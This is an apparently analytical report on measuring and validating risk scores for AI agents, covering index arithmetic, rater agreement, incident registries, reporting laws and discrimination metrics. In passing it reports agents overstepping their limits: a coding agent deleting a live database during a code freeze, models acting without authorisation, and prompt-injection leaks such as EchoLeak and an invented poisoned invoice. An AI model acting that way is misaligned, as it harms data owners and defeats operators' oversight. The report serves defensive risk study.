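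Multiplying likelihood by impact is sound when both are real quantities, such as incidents per run and euros per incident. Multiplying ratings can misrank agents when each step on the scale stands for a constant multiple. If every extra point of likelihood or impact means ten times as much, the ratings are logarithms, and expected loss depends on their sum. An agent rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact then has the same expected loss as one rated 3 for both, since each pair sums to 6, but multiplying the ratings gives the first agent a score of 5 and the second a score of 9.

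Designers can avoid the problem by listing the result for each combination of levels in a table, so that someone has to defend each cell, or by tying the levels to measured quantities, such as the share of actions that a person reviews. Older scales have the same weakness. Spring and colleagues have objected that the CVSS formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

### Double counting

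The standard reference on building indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 2008). It deals with rankings of countries, but its arithmetic also applies to risk indices for agents. If two inputs with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, the index gives that thing a weight of w₁ + w₂, even if its designers didn't intend it.

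Correlation between inputs is a warning sign of double counting, but it doesn't prove it. In the handbook's example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website have a correlation of 0.88. These indicators might count one fact twice, or they might measure two separate aspects of how firms adopt technology. According to the handbook, designers must consider what the indicators mean as well as the statistics to decide which is the case.

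By that standard, Adversa AI's defence of its own overlap is reasonable in principle. It rates shell access under both attack surface (A) and blast radius (B), arguing that A measures how easily an attacker can reach the shell and B measures how much damage the shell allows. But the rubric doesn't keep the two separate. The tool execution factor under A covers file system access and credential exposure, which also have their own factors under B. A rater who learns that an agent can read stored passwords therefore has grounds to raise both A and B.

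A practical check is to change one fact about an agent and list every input that changes as a result. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) multiplies likelihood by impact, then applies modifiers for contextual sensitivity, governance tier, technical exposure, deployment risk and residual risk. Moving an agent from a warehouse to a hospital could raise the impact, the contextual sensitivity, the governance tier (which draws on the EU's AI Act) and the deployment risk. Each increase can be justified on its own, but together they might give the sector more weight in the score than anything the agent can do.

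### Compensation

The weights in an average set the rate at which good ratings offset bad ones. Under AIRQ, an agent that gets one point worse on tool execution (weighted 15%) can offset that by improving about two points on output processing (7%). The OECD handbook notes that designers usually think of weights as measures of importance, although in an average they function as trade-offs.

Compensation matters most for safeguards. Suppose the accounts assistant, which sends email without a clerk's approval, runs in an excellent sandbox (3) with excellent monitoring (3) and a basic input filter (1), but has no limits on its actions (0) and no output filter (0). The five ratings add up to 7, which AIRQ treats as adequate. If a malicious invoice causes the assistant to email the list of unpaid bills to a stranger, the sandbox won't stop it because email is a permitted tool, and monitoring will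 record the leak only after it has happened.

The handbook also describes rules that penalize low ratings more heavily. A geometric mean multiplies the ratings and takes a root, so one low rating reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary mean. The assistant's ratings (1, 3, 0, 0, 3) have an ordinary mean of 1.4 but a geometric mean of 0. An agent with more balanced ratings (1, 1, 2, 1, 2) has the same ordinary mean and a geometric mean of 1.32. Non-compensatory rules don't let high ratings offset low ones at all. These rules can penalize an agent too much. For example, an agent that can't send anything out doesn't need an output filter, but a zero for the missing filter would reduce its overall score to zero.

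The right rule for combining safeguard scores depends on how an attack would proceed. If an attack must pass an input filter and then an approval step, and each independently stops 90% of attempts, only 1% succeed, because each safeguard catches most of what the other misses. If the attacker can choose between email and a web form, a filter that stops 99% of hostile emails doesn't stop attacks through the form. A single sum over all safeguards treats both cases alike.

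### How far the ranking depends on the weights

The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", including equal weights, which can hide a lack of evidence for any others. Since no one can prove the weights correct, designers should vary them and report how the rankings change. The handbook recommends doing the same with the other choices behind an index: which inputs to include, how to scale them, how to fill in missing data and which formula to use. Uncertainty analysis shows how much the results change when all these choices vary, and sensitivity analysis then shows how much each choice contributes to that change.

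The example below uses three invented agents, each rated from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) on three inputs. The last four columns give each agent's weighted average, with its rank in brackets. In the last three columns, the named input has a weight of 60% and the other two have 20% each.

| Invented agent | Attack surface | Blast radius | Weakness of safeguards | Equal weights | Surface 60% | Blast radius 60% | Safeguards 60% |
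|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software release agent | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.7 (1) | 6.0 (3) | 7.6 (1) | 6.4 (1) |
| Accounts assistant | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5.7 (2) | 6.6 (1) | 5.0 (2) | 5.4 (2) |
| Web research agent | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4.7 (3) | 6.4 (2) | 3.6 (3) | 4.0 (3) |

The release agent comes first in three of the four weightings and last in the other. It loses first place once attack surface counts for more than 50%, if the other two inputs share the remaining weight equally. If every possible combination of weights is equally likely, the release agent comes first in 72% of them, the assistant in 17% and the research agent in 11%. With equal weights, using a geometric mean instead of the average doesn't change the order. A team with time to examine one agent should therefore pick the release agent, unless it has a reason to give attack surface more than half the weight. Only disagreement about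 attack surface changes the decision, so that is where further argument would be useful.

The ranks in real indices are often less stable than they appear. JRC (2017) audited a country index called the CRI by varying its weights, its formula and its estimates of missing values. The ranks were robust for only one-third of the countries, although the auditors still judged the index reliable and statistically coherent. In the blended agent index from *Recursive Governance*, lowering the weight on impact and autonomy from 0.6 to below about 0.39 again puts the indexer with 60 read-only tools above an agent that values collateral.

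Ratings should be treated the same way as weights. Adversa AI has low confidence in its ratings for input and output filters, which its raters often infer or take from vendors' claims. For an agent with A = 8, B = 4 and D = 7, lowering one of those ratings by a single point reduces the score from 4.00 to 3.65 and changes the label from medium to high risk. Adversa AI adds a written review for agents within 0.3 of a boundary between its four groups. But D is always a whole number, so an agent with D = 6 gets no review for its D value, even though one more generous rating would make it "adequate".

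Even if all three invented agents had kept their ranks under every weighting, the ranking could have been wrong because the inputs omitted whatever causes incidents. According to the handbook, robustness does not guarantee a sensible index, and a sound theory of what is being measured is more important.

### Agreement between raters

The best evidence on how often raters disagree comes from CVSS, which has had far more users than any agent index. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users each rate four security problems of common types. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient:

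agreement = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance if raters chose at random)

A coefficient of 1 means that everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The CVSS question about "scope" asks whether a flaw affects resources beyond the vulnerable component. For all five flaws used to test this question, about 60% of users chose one answer and 40% the other. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to getting "10 coin tosses". With the answers coded as 0 and 1, a 60/40 split has a variance of 0.24, against 0.25 for random choice, so the coefficient is only 0.04.

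Users also disagreed about whether one kind of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker stores malicious code on a web page, requires any action by the victim; 58% said it did. These disagreements can change a flaw's priority. For a typical cross-site scripting flaw that needs no privileges and does limited damage, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives a score from 5.4 (Medium) to 7.2 (High), depending on the answers to these two questions.

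Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than before. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy in the main study. Participants who correctly answered questions about cases in the official documentation rated more accurately, but 30% of participants had never read it. This suggests that, for agent indices, providing worked examples and using raters who have studied them will make scores more consistent than hiring experienced raters will. Some inconsistency is deliberate, however. One participant chose an attack route arbitrarily because the resulting score felt right.

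The agreement statistic also assumes that ordinal options are evenly spaced. The coefficient was 0.75 when users split roughly 60 to 30 between "network" and "adjacent network" as the route of an attack, but 0.33 when they split 70 to 30 between "network" and "local". Wunder and colleagues attribute the difference to this assumption, because "local" is two steps from "network" while "adjacent network" is only one. Anyone testing an agent index should therefore also report how often raters put an agent in the same band, since the band usually determines what happens next.

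Some designers now use language models as raters, which makes scoring faster but doesn't stop raters from disagreeing. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) had four models assess the same collection of agent skills and kept the rest of the procedure fixed.

| Model used as rater | Skills flagged as vulnerable | Mean CVSS score | Skills rated high-risk |
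|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 2.97 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-7B | 78% | 3.42 | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43% | 5.86 | 25% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 35% | 0.59 | 0% |

The model that flagged the most skills did not give the highest scores, so the models differ in more than strictness, and shifting each model's scores by a constant would not make them agree. These models are small by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may agree more closely. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several models, which reduces errors particular to one model but not errors the models share.

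Models may also agree with human raters because they remember published scores from their training data. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the ratings of three language models and checked them against existing human ratings for nine known software flaws. They describe the match as close. The models reproduced every CVSS answer for seven of the nine flaws, but for SSVC, a decision tree that tells an organisation how urgently to act on a flaw, they did so for only one. All nine flaws date from 2014 to 2019 and have public CVSS ratings, so the models may have remembered those answers instead of working them out. A fair test needs agents or flaws without published scores.

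Raters can also agree closely because a scale gives nearly everything the same grade, which doesn't help anyone set priorities. Mansour Bahar and Wazan used the same three models to rate 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, on CVSS, SSVC and two other scales. They found that scores varied little from one attack to another and concluded that many of the factors in these scales do not suit such attacks. Averaging the three ratings and rounding the result may have contributed by removing some of the variation.

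### Agreement between rival indices

Two indices meant to measure the same property should rank the same agents in a similar order. The comparison has to use ranks because the same number can mean different things on different scales. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compares versions 2 and 3 of CVSS on 113 flaws and finds a mean exploitability score of 8.26 in version 2 and 2.89 in version 3. Most of this gap comes from the scales, since the maximum exploitability score is 10 in version 2 but only 3.9 in version 3. The two means are 83% and 74% of their respective maximums.

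Comparing levels also gives a different result from comparing ranks in the skills benchmark. Hossain and colleagues compare CVSS with their own score, which rates five dimensions of agent risk, including whether an action is reversible and whether a skill becomes more dangerous in combination with others. They stress that the two scores diverge, because CVSS gives low scores to malicious data exposure and supply chain skills that their own method flags as suspicious. But ranking the seven categories of malicious skill by the sum of their five average ratings gives almost the same order as CVSS. Only the bottom two categories swap places, and the rank correlation is 0.96, where 1 would be an identical order. On this evidence, the new dimensions mainly change how serious the categories look rather than their order. However, category averages can hide larger differences between individual skills,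 and the choice of language model influenced both scores, which may make them agree more than independent measurements would.

When indices disagree, one may be wrong, or they may measure different things. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* favours the second explanation for the frameworks it compares, which include EPSS and SSVC. This is plausible for a severity grade and a probability of exploitation, but it could be used to explain away any disagreement unless each index's developers state in advance what it measures. A mismatch can then be checked against that statement. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) looks at 13 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. By the definition of Microsoft's Exploitability Index, all 13 should have received its top rating, but they were rated lower. These ratings are errors by the index's own standard, so a difference in purpose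 can't explain them.

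## What records of agent incidents contain and omit

To test directly whether an index predicts harm, researchers must compare agents' scores with what those agents later did, which requires records of failures. Public records now describe hundreds of failures, but sources differ in which events they count. Most records omit the agent's tools and permissions, and the records don't show how many runs ended without trouble.

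### Which events count

Two events from the summer of 2025 show the main dividing line, which is between realised harm and demonstrated capability. In July, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes this as realised harm because a real party lost data. In June, researchers had demonstrated EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot described above. The registry paper classes it as a demonstrated capability because nobody has documented harm to a customer, even though the paper it cites for EchoLeak has "real-world" in its title.

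Neither near misses nor demonstrated exploits harm anyone, but near misses happen in ordinary use. Their number should therefore rise as agents complete more runs, just as the number of incidents does. The number of demonstrated exploits depends mainly on how many researchers are looking and which products they choose to attack. A combined count would not track near misses or exploits.

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, CISA and the NSA) issued voluntary guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the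 agent to take it. A control incident need not cause harm. A "control near-miss" is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The table applies both approaches to the two real events and to four invented ones involving the accounts assistant.

| Event | Classification by harm | Classification under the October 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
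| Replit agent deletes a live database during a code freeze | Incident | Control incident |
| Researchers demonstrate EchoLeak | Demonstrated exploit | Outside the definition, because the attacker's email directed the agent |
| A hidden line in a real invoice makes the assistant send a thief the list of unpaid bills (invented) | Incident | Outside the definition, for the same reason |
| The assistant sends a supplier the wrong payment date, which costs €40 of a clerk's time (invented) | Incident | Outside the definition, because the assistant stayed within its task |
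| Unprompted, the assistant opens a folder that its instructions put off limits, and does nothing with the contents (invented) | Near miss | Control incident |
| Unprompted, the assistant tries to change a supplier's bank details, but its read-only account blocks the attempt (invented) | Neither, because the boundary held | Probably a control near-miss |

The fifth row is the easiest to misread, because the same event is a near miss in one record and a full incident in another. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes similar real events in UK government tests, where agents took unauthorised actions against real online projects without causing any known harm. Assessors must also decide which actions are "significant" under the definition, and the agencies list severity scores for incidents as future work.

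Excluding attacks suits the guidance's purpose. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* frames the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, and an agent that obeys a stranger's email poses a different engineering problem. But the exclusion makes control incidents a poor outcome for testing most risk indices. AIRQ, for example, gives external data the second-largest weight in its attack-surface rating because outsiders can hide instructions in that data. A test that counted only control incidents would discard the events this rating is supposed to predict. Control incidents are better suited to testing ratings of autonomy and of limits on an agent's actions.

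The OECD separates AI incidents, which lead to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. EchoLeak is a hazard under this definition. As Ezell and colleagues quote it, the definition covers harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of rights. It is unclear whether €40 of a clerk's time would qualify. An insurer might still want to count such small losses, since ten wrong dates a year cost money, while a regulator might not. Assessors should choose a definition before looking at the scores, because a choice made afterwards can favour the index.

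### How the Agent Incident Registry was built

Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, press reports and court records. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed each proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a supporting quotation, and set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support.

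The number of records is a poor guide to the number of victims, because a record can represent a single event, a software flaw or a whole campaign. An attack that plants many malicious packages counts once, however many people download them. A research demonstration that ran the researchers' code on the machines of 16 people without their consent also counts once.

Kumar and colleagues warn that the overlap between their sources cannot be used to estimate how many events the registry missed, because the sources were not random samples. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, a method called capture-recapture. If two independent lists hold 100 incidents each and share 50, the estimated total is 100 × 100 ÷ 50 = 200. But incident databases often draw on the same news reports, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete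 than they are.

### What its 487 records show

The registry sorts events into four classes by how they became public. "In the wild" means an attack or attempted attack that someone observed in use. A "safety failure" is an event that no attacker triggered. The other two classes are research demonstrations and flaws that researchers reported through responsible disclosure.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
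|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The overall share of 38% mostly reflects the mix of classes. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 27% without any agent becoming safer. Mistakes that harm nobody rarely reach the press or, as a result, the registry, so the 95% for safety failures doesn't show that agents' mistakes nearly always cause harm.

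Many of the registry's records concern physically embodied autonomous systems, exposures in which an AI system was the target, or people acting on a model's output, rather than the actions of tool-using agents. A generative system itself acted in 336 records, and 81 of these (24%) involve realised harm. Only 38 of the 92 safety failures are in this group, and 34 of those 38 involve realised harm. Researchers testing an index for language-model agents therefore have far fewer relevant cases than the registry's total.

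The share of records that involve realised harm, 24%, depends heavily on who publishes them. One independent research site is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involves realised harm. Without that site, the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person checked them all. Because the second person could see the curator's decisions, Kumar and colleagues do not report a rate of agreement. They flag 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent acted. They work for Anaconda, which sells agent-security products, and acknowledge that this creates a conflict of interest in choosing and labelling events. They plan a corrections process independent of Anaconda, but it was not running when they froze the data.

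The most serious gap for validating a risk index is the lack of data on tools. The registry has a field for the tools an agent could access, but its value is "unknown" in all 487 records. Researchers therefore cannot use these records to test whether agents with more powerful tools do more harm, which is the central assumption of any index built on tool privilege. Data on the agent's authority, whether its actions were reversible and the size of financial losses are also too sparse to analyse. The records provide little evidence about safeguards, because the sources for 390 of them do not report how any safeguard performed. The registry does label autonomy, and harm is more common in its records of highly autonomous agents. However, those records also more often belong to classes of disclosure in which harm is common anyway, so autonomy may not explain the difference.

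Kumar and colleagues offer their registry as a way to find what security tests leave out, and they claim none of these other uses for it. It works well for finding those gaps. InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases, consists entirely of indirect prompt injections. It has no counterpart to the registry's 92 safety failures, which include destructive shell commands that no attacker asked for. An index that predicts InjecAgent results well could still be no help in predicting events like the Replit deletion.

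### Vendors' counts and the delay before disclosure

Manifold Security, a security vendor, keeps its own ledger of 59 incidents, with a median of 70 days to disclosure. Only 12% of entries, or about seven, give the exact model and version. For the other 52 or so, an assessor could not tell exactly which model was running. These figures come from a vendor and cover a small number of incidents.

The delay in disclosure affects any test with a closing date. If half of all incidents take more than 70 days to become public, at most half of those from the final 70 days of an observation period will be public when it ends. The latest version of an agent will look safer than earlier versions partly because some of its failures are not yet public. The median excludes incidents that nobody has disclosed, so the true delay is probably longer.

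In 2026, the largest laboratories sometimes took months to detect, report or confirm an incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga gives three examples. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. The executive adds that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so a victim may have deleted the evidence before learning of the incident.

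The same article shows that incident counts are only approximate. It puts the laboratories' own disclosures of unauthorised actions in training and evaluation between July and October 2026 at roughly 30. Its author's tally, which adds other documented instances, is more than 80.

### How a loose definition produces figures near 90%

Surveys give much higher figures than registries. *AI Incident Response*, published by Galileo, a vendor of tools for evaluating AI systems, reports that 84.9% of AI teams had experienced incidents in the previous six months and 8.4% had not. The survey asked about AI systems in general, so these figures are not specific to agents. Galileo's discussion of how AI systems fail includes gradual loss of performance, which may harm nobody.

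The unit also inflates the figure. A team counts as affected after a single event, so the share of affected teams rises with the amount of work each team does, even if its systems are very reliable. The invented fleet had 15 incidents in 1,000,000 runs. Suppose that ten teams share its agents and that each incident is equally likely to fall on any team. The expected share of teams with at least one incident is

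1 − (9/10)¹⁵ = 79%

although only 1.5 runs in 100,000 ended in an incident. If the teams also counted 30 near misses, there would be 45 events, and the expected share would be 99%. A survey of these teams would suggest that failure is almost universal. Both statements about the fleet are true, but only the rate per run helps to judge an agent or set a premium.

### The missing denominator

An incident rate needs a count of incidents and a measure of exposure. Public records have no measure of exposure and an incomplete count. The relationship is

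reported incidents = runs × incidents per run × share of incidents reported

A registry gives the number of reported incidents. The amount of agent use, the rate of incidents per use and the fraction of incidents reported are all unknown, so a rise in reports could mean more use, less reliable agents or better reporting.

Companies probably report only a small share of agent incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with the securities filings of companies that provided or deployed the systems. For 1,901 incidents, filings were available from before and after the event, and the companies had reported fewer than 2% of these. This shows that the organisations that know most about each event contribute little to the public record. Two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents came from an OECD monitor that groups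 news reports. The finding does not directly measure concealment, because US law requires companies to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor. The incidents also cover all kinds of AI, not only agents.

An organisation may watch an agent more closely because its risk score is high, which would make incidents involving low-scoring agents more likely to go unrecorded. This would damage a validation more than equal under-reporting, which would lower every rate by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose the company with the invented fleet detects every incident in the medium and high bands but only one in four in the low band. The three recorded incidents in the low band would then represent twelve actual incidents, and the true rate would be 2.0 per 100,000 runs, the same as in the medium band. The recorded rates in these two bands would differ only because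 the company had used the index to decide which agents to watch closely.

### An attempt to compare incidents with usage

Car safety can be measured in deaths per vehicle-mile. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar measure for frontier AI, meaning systems at or near the state of the art. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a stake in the market for insuring agents. Because no public source counts both incidents and runs, the team built one index of incidents and another of usage, and compared which had grown faster.

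The incident index combines four series: entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI, lawsuits about such systems, and two series built from enforcement data at OpenAI and Anthropic, such as content removed and accounts banned. The usage index combines five: monthly Gemini users, weekly ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed (the text fragments that models read and write), and business spending on access to models, which is given double weight. Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in 2023, where data existed, and averaged the series within each index.

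By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio is

3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196

so reported incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues read this as a sign that frontier AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use, but call the result "directional but not definitive".

They tested it by leaving out series. Dropping any one gives a ratio between 0.112 and 0.309, and dropping two still gives a fall in 35 of 36 cases. In the exception, they removed both the incident database and the lawsuits, which left only the company data. The ratio then rose sharply, partly because those data are incomplete for 2023. Every version that shows a fall therefore includes the press-based incident database or the lawsuits, which depend on public attention and trends in litigation as well as on harm.

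Leaving out individual series also cannot correct for a bias that affects the whole public record. If the share of incidents that become public fell from 10% to 2%, the ratio would drop by 80% with no change in reliability. Trout and colleagues suspect that, in the incident database, growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of rising media interest. In their only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 and its messages 5.8-fold, which lowers the ratio by 12.5% in a year. The combined indices imply a larger average fall of about 56% a year.

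The other stated limits matter more for agents. The usage data mostly describe consumers talking to chatbots, while the insurance question concerns agents used by companies, which have reason to keep failures quiet. The incident index mixes harm that happened with misuse that a company stopped and allegations in court. Three yearly values are too few to establish a statistical trend. The ratio has no absolute scale, so an insurer cannot convert 0.196 into incidents per 100,000 runs. It also doesn't show whether a few very large losses have replaced many small ones.

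### What reporting duties will supply

Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to the public. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The accounts assistant would probably not count as high-risk, since it only answers questions about invoices. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A 2025 draft of the code of practice for these providers asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to use.

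A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These are mainly incidents involving deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, for example after a model is stolen or its developer loses control of it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places a similar duty on frontier developers but gives them 72 hours to report, while California generally allows 15 days.

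These duties should reveal severe events that companies would otherwise have kept private, with dates and a first account of what happened. The reports would help set a minimum count of such events, but they would add little to the record on ordinary agents. A deletion like the one on Replit, with no death or injury, would probably fall outside California's law. The state duties apply to the model's developer, but the company that deploys an agent decides its tools and permissions. None of the laws requires anyone to count runs. California will publish its reports only as anonymised summaries, so nobody can match them to an agent's score.

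The October 2026 guidance could lead to broader records because it also covers near misses. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it asks organisations to meet existing legal duties, share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible. But the sharing is voluntary, and organisations that report more will appear to have more incidents. Common formats do not exist yet. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop asked for them, and for contract terms on who must notify whom. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

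### The fields a record needs

An incident record can help validate a risk index only if an assessor can use it to reconstruct the agent's score before the event and count the event toward an incident rate. The table lists the fields this requires and how well public sources report each one.

| Field | Why a test needs it | State of public records |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version, harness, tools, permissions and approval settings at the time | To work out the agent's score | Tool access unknown in all 487 registry records; exact model and version in 12% of Manifold's entries |
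| Score and ratings from before the event | Some indices raise a rating after an incident | Not among the registry's fields |
| Dates on which the event began, came to light and became public | To match the event to the right version of the agent and allow for late reports | 865 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched have only the database's listing date |
| Trigger, action and outcome | To separate attacks from uninstructed actions, and harm from near misses | Mostly present in the registry |
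| Safeguards in place, and whether they held | To test ratings of defences | Missing for 390 of 487 registry records |
| Size of the loss | To test severity as well as frequency | Too sparse in the registry to analyse |
| Runs by every agent, including those without incidents | To calculate rates | Absent |

An incident narrative helps with prevention, but it needs supporting evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give investigators access on request, since much of this is too sensitive to publish. Eurasia Review's article adds that a record should separate observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intent, and should not use the agent's own explanation in place of logs. The TechRadar article recommends using logs from the systems the agent acted on, stored where the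 agent cannot alter them. For the accounts assistant, this means checking the mail server's record of what was sent as well as the assistant's report that it sent the right message.

The company that runs an agent can already get most of these fields, even if no outsider can see them. The last one takes the most discipline because it requires entries for agents with no incidents. In the invented fleet, a monthly record would have 100 rows, and at least 85 of them would show no incident all year. Those rows account for most of the million runs, and without them the company could count its 15 incidents but could not calculate a rate for any band.

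## Whether higher scores go with more incidents (discrimination)

A company that records every agent's score, runs and incidents can measure discrimination in several ways. The same index can look good on one measure and useless on another. The right measure depends on the decision the index is meant to support.

### Concordance

Concordance is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an incident has a higher score than a randomly chosen run without one, counting a tie as half. It is 1 for a perfect index and 0.5 for one that orders runs at random. A value below 0.5 means that runs with incidents tend to get lower scores. Concordance is usually called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of incidents caught against the share of harmless runs flagged at every cut-off.

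In the invented fleet, each run's score is its agent's band. Nearly all of the million runs are harmless, so about 60% of the harmless runs are in the low band, 30% in the medium band and 10% in the high band.

| Band of the incident run (invented data) | Share of the 15 incidents | Harmless runs in lower bands | Harmless runs in the same band | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 × (0 + 0.3) = 0.06 |
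| Medium | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.30 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.05) = 0.38 |

The contributions add up to an AUROC of 0.74. If each incident involved a different agent, the same calculation over agents instead of runs would give 0.78, so anyone publishing an AUROC should specify the unit, such as runs or agents.

AUROC also treats all incidents alike. A wrong payment date that costs €40 counts as much as a leak that costs €40,000, and an index could reach 0.74 by ranking agents well only on cheap mistakes. A company that cares mainly about severe losses should calculate a separate AUROC for them, although it will have few to work with.

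### Precision, recall and the reviewer's workload

AUROC doesn't depend on how common incidents are. If every band in the fleet had a hundred times as many incidents, the AUROC would still be 0.74, but a reviewer's workload would be very different. Two other measures capture this difference. Recall is the share of all incidents that fall among the flagged runs, and precision is the share of flagged runs that end in an incident.

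| Runs reviewed (invented data) | Number of runs | Incidents caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 100,000 | 6 | 40% | 0.006% |
| High and medium bands | 400,000 | 12 | 80% | 0.003% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 15 | 100% | 0.0015% |

Reviewing every high-band run would catch 6 of the 15 incidents, but would mean reading about 16,700 runs for each incident caught. At two minutes per run, that is roughly 560 hours per incident, which hardly any company would pay for.

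The same scores are far more useful for choosing which agents to examine. The ten agents in the high band had six incidents between them. Ten agents chosen at random would have had 1.5 on average, since every agent in the fleet completes the same number of runs. If each incident involved a different agent, six of the ten high-band agents would have had one, a precision of 60%. However, an index that scores agents gives every run by an agent the same score, so finding the few bad runs takes a monitor that scores individual steps.

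### Incident rate ratios

A rate ratio compares two groups of agents directly:

rate ratio = (incidents ÷ runs in group 1) ÷ (incidents ÷ runs in group 2)

In the fleet, the high band has 12 times the incident rate of the low band, and the medium band has 4 times the low band's rate. A ratio is easier to explain than an AUROC, and it shows where on the scale the index separates agents. However, the ratio of 12 is based on only three low-band incidents. One more would lower it to 9, and one fewer would raise it to 18.

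The ratio also depends on the unit of exposure. If high-band runs average 40 tool calls and low-band runs average 4, a ratio of 12 per run would be only 1.2 per tool call. The per-run ratio is more useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent, while the per-call ratio helps show whether high-band agents are riskier at each step or simply take more steps.

### Does autonomy predict harm?

Most agent indices give an agent a higher score if it acts without approval. One argument for this is that autonomous agents appear in more harmful incidents, so autonomy predicts harm. The Agent Incident Registry seems to support this. Among its 336 records where a generative system itself acted, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for copilots that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

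The argument depends on several premises, including that fully autonomous agents appear in more harmful records. They appear in 32, compared with 40 for semi-autonomous agents, 7 for assistants and 2 for copilots. Fully autonomous agents have the highest share of records that are harmful, but semi-autonomous agents have the highest number.

Failures of different kinds of agent also become public in different ways, which can distort comparisons between them. Demonstrations by researchers and responsibly disclosed flaws, which rarely harm anyone, make up 92% of the records on assistants but only 44% of those on fully autonomous agents. Standardisation can correct for this difference by keeping each group's share of harmful records within each class of disclosure, then recalculating the group's overall share as if all groups had the same mix of classes. When Kumar and colleagues did this for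 the full catalogue of 487 records, the steep rise disappeared.

| Autonomy shown in the event | Harmful records among the 336 | Share that were attacks in use or safety failures | Harmful share of the 336, standardised | Harmful share of all 487, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| Approval-gated copilot | 2 of 25 (8%) | 8% | 28% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 31% | 22% | 34% |
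| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 56% | 32% | 45% |

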